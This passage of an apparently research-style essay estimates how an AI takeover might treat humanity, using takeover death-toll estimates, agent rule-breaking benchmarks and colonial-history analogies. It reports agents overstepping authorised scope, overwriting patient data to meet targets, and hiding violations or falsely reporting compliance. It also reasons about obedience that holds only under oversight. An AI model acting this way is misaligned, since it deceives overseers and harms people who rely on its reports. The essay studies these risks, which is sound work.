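An AI may also care more about the near future than about galaxies it would reach in a billion years. If it discounts the future at a rate r per year, it values something that happens t years later at e^(−rt) times as much as the same thing now. Delaying everything it wants by t years therefore loses it this share of the total value:

1 − e^(−rt) ≈ rt, when rt is small

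If an AI discounts the future at 1% a year, a month's delay loses it about one part in 1,200 of the future's value. That is 50 million times the loss that Ord's figures imply for a perfectly patient AI.

Greenblatt says slight caring could fail if an AI thought a month's delay would lose it much more than one part in a million. A discount rate of 0.0012% a year is enough to make a month's delay lose it one part in a million. At that rate, an AI would value something 58,000 years away half as much as the same thing now. Someone who prefers £100 today to £101 next year has a discount rate at least 800 times as high.

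Greenblatt offers some reassurance, since an impatient AI would value a slow takeover less and be more willing to accept a deal from humans. This holds for an AI that discounts the future at 50% a year, which would lose more than three-quarters of the value in a three-year takeover. But at 1% a year, it would lose only 3%. Such an AI could be willing to wait three years to take over but unwilling to delay a month for people's sake, unless it cared about them much more than slightly.

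The more impatient an AI is, the more likely it is to move people into shelters rather than leave the Earth intact, because this could delay it less. One commenter thought it would matter a lot whether an AI began expanding with material from the Earth or went first to the Moon and Mercury. Greenblatt replied that an AI could build on Earth at full speed until it could make shelters, pause just long enough to move people into them, and then continue. He thought this would probably delay the AI by less than a month, while leaving the Earth intact and growing in space would probably delay it by less than a year.

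Christiano mentions another kind of preference that would make sparing people a large sacrifice for an AI. It might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, in which case no number of other planets would make up for losing this one.

Ministers in London were impatient too about the gold at Kakamega, which would still have been there after the land commission reported.

An AI might also be willing to spare people but neglect to do so. Officials at Wybalenna wanted the Aboriginal people to survive, but housed them in damp huts with poor water. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are bad at very small tasks that take few resources and have nothing to do with their main work. He thinks this kind of neglect is plausible but unlikely in an AI, because an AI might handle such tasks better than human organisations do, while running a huge industrial expansion.

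### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt tried to combine these dangers with the chance that an AI would have some reason to keep people alive. All his figures assume a takeover has happened. He defines extinction as the death of every human within 300 years as a result of the takeover.

| Given an AI takeover | Greenblatt's guess |
| --- | --- |
| The AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive | 85% |
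| It has such a motive, and the motive is enough to save people from industrial expansion | About 70% |
| Industrial expansion kills a large share of people | 25% |
| Industrial expansion causes extinction | 15% |
| Average share of people killed by industrial expansion | 30% |
| Average share killed by the takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 25% |
| The takeover itself causes extinction, if expansion does not | 5% |
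| An AI that actively wants to kill or drastically alter people causes many deaths | 8% |
| An AI of that kind causes extinction | 4% |
| **Extinction from any cause** | **About 25%** |
| **Average share of people killed by all causes** | **About 50%** |

The 85% includes motives from trade as well as from the AI's own caring. In reply to a commenter, Greenblatt suggested that trade contributed perhaps 60% of this and caring 40%. He put the chance that impatience, rivalry or neglect would defeat a slight motive at about 20%, and 0.85 × 0.8 gives roughly 70%. He also gave a 30% chance that the AI would spend more than a thousandth of its resources on keeping people alive, which would usually overcome those obstacles, so he lowered the 20% to about 15%. His estimate of how many people would survive is slightly higher because some AIs may not want to expand quickly.

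The three causes of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he thinks about 35% of people die. The average share killed is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

The result depends mostly on Greenblatt's 85% chance that an AI would have some motive to spare humans. The reader on Redwood's site who gave a 1% chance of caring put the chance of any motive, including trade, at no more than 10–15%. If 15% replaces 85% and the rest of Greenblatt's method stays the same, the AI has a strong enough motive in only about 12% of takeovers. In most of the others, expansion would probably kill most people.

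Greenblatt has also changed his guess about how likely a takeover would be to kill more than 99% of people. In the discussion under Soares's post, he first said 50%, then about a third, and later about 20%. None of these numbers is based on an experiment or historical record. He and Christiano both say that the exact figure matters little for what people should do now, and Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%.

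### Would a takeover kill nearly everyone or hardly anyone?

An average death toll of 50% could mean that each takeover kills half of humanity, or that half of takeovers kill everyone and the rest kill nobody. In a reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin argues that outcomes between killing everyone and killing nobody are unlikely.

His main reason is that people would fight back desperately if an AI's industry began to boil the oceans. Either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. For billions to die as a side effect while the rest lived on, the AI would have to disarm everyone almost instantly. It would also have to care enough about people to avoid killing them on purpose, but too little to avoid killing them by accident.

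Levin adds that a society's defences can hold for a long time and then collapse. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of capacity, and an army may protect civilians from massacre until it loses. He also compares a takeover to an airliner accident. Most accidents kill nobody, and about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle would kill only half the passengers. An AI whose power was growing exponentially would likewise soon be able to kill far more people than exist.

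He also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate how many galaxies it was losing. When today's AIs defy people, he writes, they have usually slipped into a hallucinating, psychotic or consciously malicious persona. Some future AI might therefore try to kill everyone even at great risk to itself, much as Trotha destroyed a workforce that the German colony needed.

Levin gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, and an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people. The remaining 63% is for fewer than 1% dying. Given a takeover, he says, about 89% of people would die on average. These figures fit together if the 63% consists of futures without a takeover, and if half of humanity dies on average in the middle group:

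(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) ≈ 0.89

If that is how he reached the 89%, most of his good outcomes are ones where people keep control, and he expects hardly any takeovers to be nearly bloodless. He and Greenblatt would then disagree about much more than how the deaths are distributed.

Levin's argument from resistance is persuasive for an AI that people can still hurt. It is weaker for one that could disarm them quickly, because their resistance would give it little reason to kill them. The airliner comparison is weaker still, since nobody chooses how many passengers survive a crash, but an AI could choose to build shelters for some of the population. Colonial wars often did end with many people dead and many alive, as when roughly half the Nama died. But in South West Africa the Germans had too few troops to kill everyone and wanted the survivors' labour, and neither would be true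 of a powerful AI with robots.

Greenblatt thinks a takeover could be nearly bloodless, partly because human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Plotters often do best by avoiding bloodshed, and he expects the same of some AIs. Two commenters objected that coup leaders spare people because they want to rule them, whereas an AI would have no use for subjects. Greenblatt answered that rulers who live off mineral wealth need very few citizens. He thinks coups are mostly bloodless because indiscriminate killing does little to help the plotters, though he admitted that it might help an AI.

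The comparison with coups fits best if an AI takes over early, while it still depends on people. A coup succeeds when soldiers, clerks and engineers go back to work under the new government, so its leaders have a reason to keep them alive. An AI that needed people to run its power stations and chip factories would have the same reason, but only until robots could do the work. Leutwein's argument for sparing the Herero as workers failed in a similar way, because Trotha saw no need for their labour.

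## Do today's AI systems keep their rules when keeping them is costly?

Researchers can test whether today's AI agents keep a rule when doing so means failing a task or completing less of it, though nobody can yet observe an AI deciding whether to delay its expansion for people's sake. AI agents are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line or a payment system. Researchers can keep the rule the same, make it harder to follow, and count how many more agents break it.

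### A safe tool that never works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve models simulated jobs in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and "self-proliferation", which includes an AI copying itself or acquiring resources. Each model had a safe tool and a forbidden one. The researchers told it that either would complete the task, and warned it what harm the forbidden one would do. The safe tool always returned an error. Over up to twelve further rounds, increasingly senior people sent the model increasingly urgent messages, for example about a deadline, lost revenue or a plan to replace the model. The forbidden tool was a stand-in, so using it was harmless.

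| Model | Used the forbidden tool before any pressure | By the end of the pressure | By the end, if the tool had a harmless-sounding name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
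| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the rounds of pressure also gave them more chances to break the rule. A scenario counted as a violation if the model used the forbidden tool in any round. If GPT-4o had a 4.7% chance of using it in each of thirteen rounds, whatever the messages said, it would use it at least once in 46.5% of scenarios (1 − 0.953¹³), almost exactly the observed rate. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same calculation gives 39%, about half the observed rate.

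So repetition could explain all of GPT-4o's rise, but not all of Gemini's. This calculation probably overstates the effect of repetition, because a model that resists in one round of a scenario is more likely than average to resist in the next. Sehwag and colleagues also found that over 90% of GPT-4o's violations came immediately after a pressure message, but they did not send neutral messages for comparison.

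### A push to finish

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did include such a comparison in *Unfinished-Bench*. They wrote 97 workplace scenarios in which an agent could fully reach its goal only by breaking a rule, such as one against releasing a payment without a second signature. They tested twelve open models, which anyone can download. In some runs the agent could stop at any time. In others the researchers told it at the start to see the task through, and if it stopped early, the software running it sent up to six reminders to keep going, each with a notice that it did not come from the user.

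Pressure to finish raised the violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in a company document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user had stated it. In the comparison runs, where the software sent only the notice and didn't tell the agent to continue, the rate was almost the same as without pressure. The instruction to finish therefore seems to have caused the increase. Half of the added violations came before any reminder had arrived.

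The agents had noticed the rules they broke. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under pressure, the agent was shown the rule before it first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 of these violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning. Agents most often gave the user's goal as their reason for overriding the rule.

The models varied widely around the averages. When the rule was in a document, six of the models broke it in at least half of the runs without any pressure, and the other six broke it in about 6% or fewer. Under pressure, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b broke the rule in 89.7% of runs, while GLM 5.3, from a Chinese developer, broke it in 1.0%. Lee and colleagues used a single software set-up and tested no proprietary models. They also instructed the models to be persistent, so their results may not carry over to models trained to be persistent.

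### Targets that honest work cannot reach

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents break rules to meet performance targets. Its updated results cover leading proprietary models of 2026. In one of its 40 scenarios, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. The model MiniMax M2.7 treated the other 25 as having "data quality issues" and overwrote their test results.

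Across twelve models, the share of runs with serious violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Newer models were not reliably better. The share was 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 21.2% for its successor, GPT-5.5.

Every scenario came in two versions, one that ordered the agent to reach a target and one that only made clear how much depended on reaching it. Violation rates averaged about 33% with the order and 29% without it. Both versions had a target, so the study doesn't measure how much less the models would cheat without one. Other AI models judged the runs, and no human checked their verdicts.

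*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) had a better control. Its agents made simulated business decisions over 30 periods and remembered earlier periods. The target rose steadily in some runs and, as the control, stayed at its starting level in others. Some agents that obeyed the rules at first began to break them as the target rose.

### Going beyond the permitted scope

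Companies that use an AI agent to test their security have to tell it which systems it may touch. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave models 30 such tasks, with and without a statement of these limits. Even with the statement, models overstepped the limits in an estimated 13.3% to 65.6% of runs, depending on the model. A model's capability did not determine how well it kept within them.

The UK's AI Security Institute found something similar when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model carried out an unauthorised simulated attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, because it judged the action harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The tests ran without OpenAI's usual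 safeguards, and the institute warned that the model may have behaved differently because it realised it was in a simulation.

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI shelved the model's planned release in September 2026 because the model did not stay within its authorised scope or describe its own work accurately enough. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, finds it difficult to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles. Customers want agents that do not give up, so developers also lose something when their models stay within scope.

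### What would a model trade for a human life?

Most of these rules protect money, records or computer systems. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked more directly how models value people. It had them choose many times between two outcomes, each a number N of some good X, such as lives saved in a particular country. It then fitted a curve to the choices:

U(N) = a ln N + b

U is how much the model seems to value the outcome, and a and b differ for each good. Setting the curves for two goods equal gives an exchange rate between them. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

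The same logarithm made an AI devote a fixed share of its resources to humans in the earlier example of proportional caring. The curve does not show that GPT-4o cares proportionally, because it describes only the model's answers to hypothetical questions, and the model had no budget to spend. When the largest models could answer some other questions freely, they chose the option with the highest value on their curves only a little over 60% of the time.

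The answers also depend on how researchers ask. The method forces a choice, so a model has to pick an option even when it has no real preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed in the abstract with their choices in concrete situations. The two agreed much better when the models could answer neutrally about abstract values. But when the models could also answer neutrally in the concrete situations, many kept choosing "depends" or "equal", and the agreement fell to zero or became negative. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models rank countries differently depending on the deployment setting.

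The answers are not random, though. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted values to the choices of seven newer models, and those values correctly predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. But the paper argues that these preferences do not necessarily affect what a model does.

### Do the violations reveal a price?

One can read the pressure experiments as showing that models have scruples but give them up under enough pressure. The models could recognize their violations. Those that Sehwag and colleagues tested answered "no" more than 99% of the time when asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool. When Li and colleagues had models judge their own runs, seven of the eleven that had broken rules called at least 82% of their violations unethical. Similarly, the British government called any departure from its Kenyan land ordinance a flagrant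 breach of trust before amending the ordinance.

Models also used forbidden tools less often where the possible harm was worse. Claude Sonnet 4 used the forbidden tool in 16.0% of the cybersecurity scenarios but only 3.7% of the biology ones, which involved things like dangerous viruses. A model might behave this way because it cared about the consequences, or because its developers had trained it especially hard to refuse anything that sounded like a biological weapon.

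But a tool's name should not affect how much pressure it takes for a model to break a rule. OpenAI's o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 15.8% of scenarios when its name sounded harmful and in 59.3% when it did not, although the warnings were the same. In two nearly identical tasks from Li and colleagues, models usually manipulated data when preparing a journal article (66.7% of runs) but rarely when applying to renew a grant (4.5%). Moving a rule from the user's message to a company document increased violations more than pressure to finish the task did.

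Ling and colleagues tested eight models as agents with a limit on how much of a portfolio they could put into a risky asset. When the user explicitly asked them to exceed the limit, all eight refused every time. But when they were only given a target for returns, two of them exceeded the limit more than 90% of the time, though nobody had asked them to. Those two seem to have learned to refuse improper requests without learning to care about the limit's purpose.

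Breaking a rule did not always help the models. In *EAIR* (2026), teams of agents handled customers under a $40 cap on payments. Stronger pressure raised breaches from 21 to 26 out of 30 episodes, but the teams met their service targets at the same low rate, 7.3%. In nearly every breach, several agents had each stayed within their own payment limits. They had access to the shared cap but did not reliably apply it to the next payment, which looks much more like confusion than like abandoning a scruple. By contrast, *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) found that models that did well at their tasks under pressure often complied much less with the rules.

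Another explanation is that the models are seeking reward, since developers reward them for finishing tasks. I think the violations still tell us something about the models' values. If training leads a model to put finishing tasks above keeping the rules, that priority is part of its values, however it arose. The experiments show that many models let a goal override a rule they understand, but they don't establish a stable amount that a model would give up to keep the rule, because the amount changes with the wording. A model that ignores a missing signature may still be unwilling to kill anyone, as are most people who cheat on their expenses.

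### Why obedience under supervision proves little

Suppose a supervised model expects overseers to catch a violation with probability p, and expects to lose L if they do, perhaps because they would retrain it. With V and C as in the cost rule, it obeys when

V + pL > C

A model with no scruples obeys if pL is large enough, like a governor who behaves well only because he fears disgrace at home. Obedience today therefore doesn't show whether a model cares or only expects correction. An AI in full control has no overseers, so pL is zero and it will keep its rules only if V alone exceeds C.

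A violation is more informative because, provided that the model understood the situation, it shows that V + pL is less than C, so V alone must be less than C. But C in these experiments is a whole task or a noticeable part of one. Lee and colleagues designed their scenarios so that an obedient agent would fall only slightly short of its goal, and even that shortfall is far larger than the billionth or less that an AI might lose by sparing humanity. A model that fails such a test could therefore still care slightly about people.

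Researchers can try to remove pL by telling a model that nobody is watching. Sehwag and colleagues did this in one of their six kinds of pressure, cutting the stated chance of a risky action being detected from over 90% to 0.01%. Violations rose, as they did under the other five. But the model had no evidence for this chance beyond the researchers' statement. If it treated the scenario as a test, it might have behaved better than it otherwise would, or worse, since nothing real was at stake.

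Overseers can also believe an AI is obeying its rules when it is hiding a violation. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader under pressure from its manager, made an illegal trade and then hid its reasoning from him. Lee and colleagues examined 20 violations by Google's Gemma 4 26B and found that in 12 of them the model had reported following the rules.

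An AI able to take over would also be far more capable than these models, and its aims might have changed through reflection, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Developers could find out directly how it would treat people it no longer had to answer to only by giving it that power, and they could not take the power back if it treated people badly.

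## How far does evidence about human rulers apply to an AI?

Nobody can safely give an AI full control to see how it treats people, so writers on AI have turned to history. They have mostly used conquests as evidence, usually to ask whether a fairly weak AI could take over.

### Conquest as a precedent

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares three early sixteenth-century invasions. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men and took the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo was answering people who thought an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. He concluded that a small force can sometimes win with only somewhat better weapons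 and cunning, even if its own leaders are fighting each other and it knows little about the country. He called the cases suggestive but said they proved nothing about AI.

The main objection was that smallpox, not cunning, had defeated the Aztecs and Incas. One critic argued that a society that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command, so its fall is weak evidence of what a small military advantage can achieve. Kokotajlo replied that even if disease cut an empire's strength by 90%, the conquerors had still beaten an enemy 1,000 times their size, instead of 10,000 times. And Afonso had no help from disease. For a while Kokotajlo limited his claim to times of chaos, but he dropped the limit after reading three long histories. In the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he likewise said that his reading had not changed his overall opinion. Another reader doubted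 that the gap in weapons was small, and quoted a military historian who put indigenous American armies thousands of years behind in military technology.

The evidence so far concerns how conquerors win, and the same conquest has been used to draw opposite lessons about how they treat people afterwards. Kokotajlo notes that the Spanish later betrayed their native allies and broke their treaties. *Cortes AI risk and the dynamics of competing conquerors* claims that the Spanish gave their allies substantial long-term benefits, and infers that AIs might keep promises to people to protect their reputation. But a reputation for honesty is useful to an AI only while it still has a use for others' cooperation.

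### Which cases are similar enough?

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of similar past events, and ask how many of them ended badly. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for superhuman AI, including dangerous inventions, defective products and the arrival of unusually intelligent species. Conquest is not among them. He considered including the disappearance of indigenous peoples, based on a projection that 90% of minority languages will die out, but left it out because much of that is assimilation, which he did not think resembled extinction.

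Freitas-Groff's classes give estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070. Much of that range comes from decisions about what to count. About half of very large animal species died out after humans reached their territory, which suggests a 50% risk. But the other great apes caused no extinctions that he knew of, so averaging over all eight great ape species gives about 6%, and averaging over 450 primate species gives 0.1%.

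Sceptics call this "reference class tennis", because each side can answer the other's class with one that suits it better. Freitas-Groff thinks the exercise still helps, since it shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a very high or very low number. The same problem arises with empires, where people can choose the Herero as an alarming precedent or the farmers of Nigeria as a reassuring one.

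A better approach is to ask why a case turned out as it did. *Analogy bank for AI safety* gives the form of an argument by analogy: B leads to C, A is sufficiently similar to B in the relevant ways, so A leads to C too. When comparing an AI to human rulers, the relevant similarities are in whatever made the rulers hold back or stop holding back.

### Differences that weaken a hopeful reading

Even if rulers with weak scruples often left people alone when this required little sacrifice, an AI with weak scruples might not, because those rulers had several reasons for restraint that an AI might lack.

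Human rulers belonged to the same species as their subjects, and they usually shared a religion with the critics of empire. Las Casas could appeal to Charles V as one Christian to another, and abolitionists could warn Parliament that God would punish Britain. An AI will probably have read all of these arguments, but it could understand them without being moved by them, just as a historian can explain why sixteenth-century Spaniards feared hell without fearing it. Common humanity was not a reliable restraint, though, since it did not stop Lothar von Trotha from ordering the extermination of the Herero in 1904.

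Rulers also needed their subjects' labour and taxes. An AI with robots would need neither, so the best evidence comes from people who were useless to their rulers and unable to threaten them. There are few such cases, and the closest are the captives on foreign slave ships and the Aboriginal people on Flinders Island after they had surrendered. Britain spent heavily on rescuing the captives, mainly because voters with strong convictions pressed for it. It gave the Aboriginal people on Flinders Island food and cottages, but most of them died. Neither case suggests that caring slightly about people is enough to give them a good life.

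The division between the metropole and its settlers helped subjects too, because ministers could keep a promise while the settlers bore most of the loss. It also gave subjects and their friends someone to appeal to, as when the Luyia petitioned the House of Commons. A single AI that had taken over would bear the whole loss from sparing people, and nobody could overrule it. Several AIs might be divided in a similar way, but people would benefit only if the AI that cared about them had power over the others.

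### Differences that weaken a gloomy reading

Even if rulers' scruples gave way once they became expensive, an AI's might not. Colonial restraint could take a percent or more of a country's income, while an AI that had already taken control might give up billionths of its resources or less.

Human rulers also had to work through people who wanted something else. Cortés invaded Mexico in defiance of his superiors and defeated the force they sent to arrest him. For decades afterwards, the Crown depended on colonists like him to carry out its laws protecting Indians. An AI could give the work of protecting people to copies of itself, which would not want anyone's land. Even a very small wish to protect people might then become an order that every copy carried out. Today's AI agents often exceed the limits their users set, so this obedience is not guaranteed. But an AI would need reliable subordinates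 for its own projects anyway, and with little extra effort it could use the same methods of control to protect people.

Obedience in subordinates has drawbacks as well as benefits, because disobedience sometimes helps the weak. Officers who shared Estorff's sense of honour might have refused a cruel order. But if an AI wanted to harm people, its copies would probably all want to as well.

A third difference is that developers can try to train an AI to care. They can also test it and start again if they dislike the result, which no parliament could do with a governor's character. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host suggested to Soares that ChatGPT and Claude mostly seem to be trying to help. Soares answered by comparing training to human evolution, as he and Yudkowsky do in their book. This analogy also has a weak point, because nobody was checking along the way what kind of creature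 evolution was producing.

Training an AI to care about humans does not guarantee that it will. Most colonial officials had a Christian upbringing that taught them to love their neighbours, which seems to have affected Glenelg a great deal and many others hardly at all. Developers can shape an AI more than a Sunday school could shape a child, but the AI may learn to look caring because its trainers reward it for that.

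### Extending the pattern to a billionth

An AI might be able to spare humanity by giving up a far smaller share of its resources than any colonial government would have had to give up to spare a people. The £20 million Britain paid slave owners was roughly 5% of its GDP, so GDP was about £400 million. A billionth of that was eight shillings a year. One part in 60 billion, the share that Ord's figures imply for a month's delay, would have been less than two pence.

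Among the measured sacrifices in the colonial cases, the smallest is the land at Kakamega and the largest is Britain's campaign against the slave trade. One is a share of land and the other a share of income, so they are not quite comparable, but they differ by a factor of about 2,500. A month of delay for an AI would be a sacrifice 400,000 times smaller than the one at Kakamega, so the pattern would have to hold far outside the measured range to apply to it.

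An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose historians found that rulers held back in 24% of cases when this took 1% of income, and in 76% of cases when it took 0.01%. They might describe the pattern with this curve:

P = (1 − q) / (1 + (c / c₀)ᵏ)

P is the chance that a ruler shows restraint, and c is the share of income the ruler would give up by doing so. The number c₀ sets how large a sacrifice rulers will typically accept, k sets how sharply the chance of restraint falls as the sacrifice grows, and q is the share of rulers who would give up nothing. The historians could fit their findings perfectly with q at either zero (c₀ = 0.1%, k = 0.5) or 20% (c₀ = 0.36%, k = 0.82).

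| Share of income given up | Chance of restraint if q is zero | Chance of restraint if q is 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 24% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 59% |
| 0.01% | 76% | 76% |
| One part in 60 billion | 99.99% | 80% |

The two curves nearly agree wherever there is evidence, but beyond that range one predicts one failure in 10,000 cases and the other predicts one in five. Historians would need about two hundred comparable cases at 0.1% of income to tell the curves apart, and they have far fewer. The Herero war suggests that q was above zero for human rulers. For AIs, q depends on what training produces, so even a perfect colonial record would not tell us its value.

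Freitas-Groff had a similar difficulty with AI accidents. He fitted several curves to the small number of deaths linked to AI systems and extended them to estimate the chance of eight billion deaths in a year. Some curves gave a chance of zero, while others, which allow for rare but enormous disasters, gave a chance as high as 1 in 10,000. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit, and he warned readers not to trust the results.

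The colonial evidence gives some support to the modest claim that the less rulers must give up to show restraint, the less likely that sacrifice is to make them abandon it. Extending this claim to a sacrifice of a billionth is fairly safe, because it relies only on the direction of the effect. But as the sacrifice shrinks towards nothing, the remaining failures come from indifference, hatred and neglect, and shrinking it further does little about indifference or hatred.

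### Would an AI overlook something so small?

Human organisations often fail to do things that would cost very little and that almost everyone in them would approve of. One reason is that decisions take attention as well as money. Suppose a government could protect a small group of people for eight shillings a year, but would have to spend £50 of staff time finding out about them, drafting an order and checking that officials obeyed it. The protection would then cost more than a hundred times as much as it appears to. A minister might sincerely value the group's safety at £10 and still never hear of the group.

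Another reason is that protecting the group may be nobody's job. Each official then always puts his own most urgent task first, so the group can go unprotected without anyone deciding that it doesn't matter.

An AI's tiny share could be large enough to avoid both problems. By the time its industry could overheat the Earth, a billionth of its power would be around 200 megawatts, enough to run a large data centre used only for thinking about people. A trillionth of the Sun's output is many times as much energy as humanity now uses. Although eight shillings could not pay a clerk for long, an AI could run a whole department for human affairs on a share too small to notice. It would also have trouble forgetting that people existed, since they wrote much of what it learned from.

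The danger is greater if the AI is many systems that each pursue a narrow task. In one experiment with today's models, agents stayed within their own payment limits but together exceeded a shared cap. Systems that build factories, launch spacecraft and dispose of heat could likewise each assume that another was looking after people. Concern for people would also come too late if the AI considered them only after its industry had overheated the Earth.

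### Which cases get remembered?

Writers who want to warn about AI naturally look for past disasters. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* lists historical parallels for thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong, using cases in which a similar pattern has already caused serious harm, such as the British colonisation of Australia and the European partition of Africa. Such a list can show that these disasters are possible, but not how common they are, because it omits the cases in which a strong power left a weak one alone.

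Kokotajlo anticipated the charge of cherry-picking, pointing out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and that he had predicted a third conquest of the same kind before hearing of Afonso. This is better than picking famous victories from all of history, but he was still looking for a success. A commenter suggested looking at failures too. The Spanish had much more trouble with the Maya, whom no single empire ruled, and the Portuguese achieved little in China or Japan.

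The historical record is likely to miss both promises that were easy to keep and peoples who were completely destroyed. Broken promises lead to wars, lawsuits and parliamentary debates, all of which leave records, while a promise that nobody was tempted to break may survive only as a clause in a forgotten treaty. A people whom settlers wiped out completely left no survivors to petition Queen Victoria the way Walter George Arthur and his companions did. Governments also publicize their own mercy. The first of these biases makes rulers look less restrained than they were, the other two make them look more restrained, and nobody knows which is strongest.

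Choosing cases in which rulers suddenly had to give up more to keep a promise, as at Kakamega and in the Black Hills, helps to separate the effect of that sacrifice from other causes. But it also overrepresents promises that were hard to keep, so the share that were broken is not evidence of how often rulers in general kept their word.

The evidence also comes from only about a dozen cases, including Kenya, the Black Hills, Peru and Bihar, and most of them are British. The British cases share a Parliament, a religious culture and sometimes the same men. Temple ran relief in both Indian famines, and Lugard, who had governed Nigeria, spoke in the debate on Kenya. If all the British cases reflect one political tradition, the dozen may amount to little more than four independent cases, from Britain, Spain, Germany and the United States.
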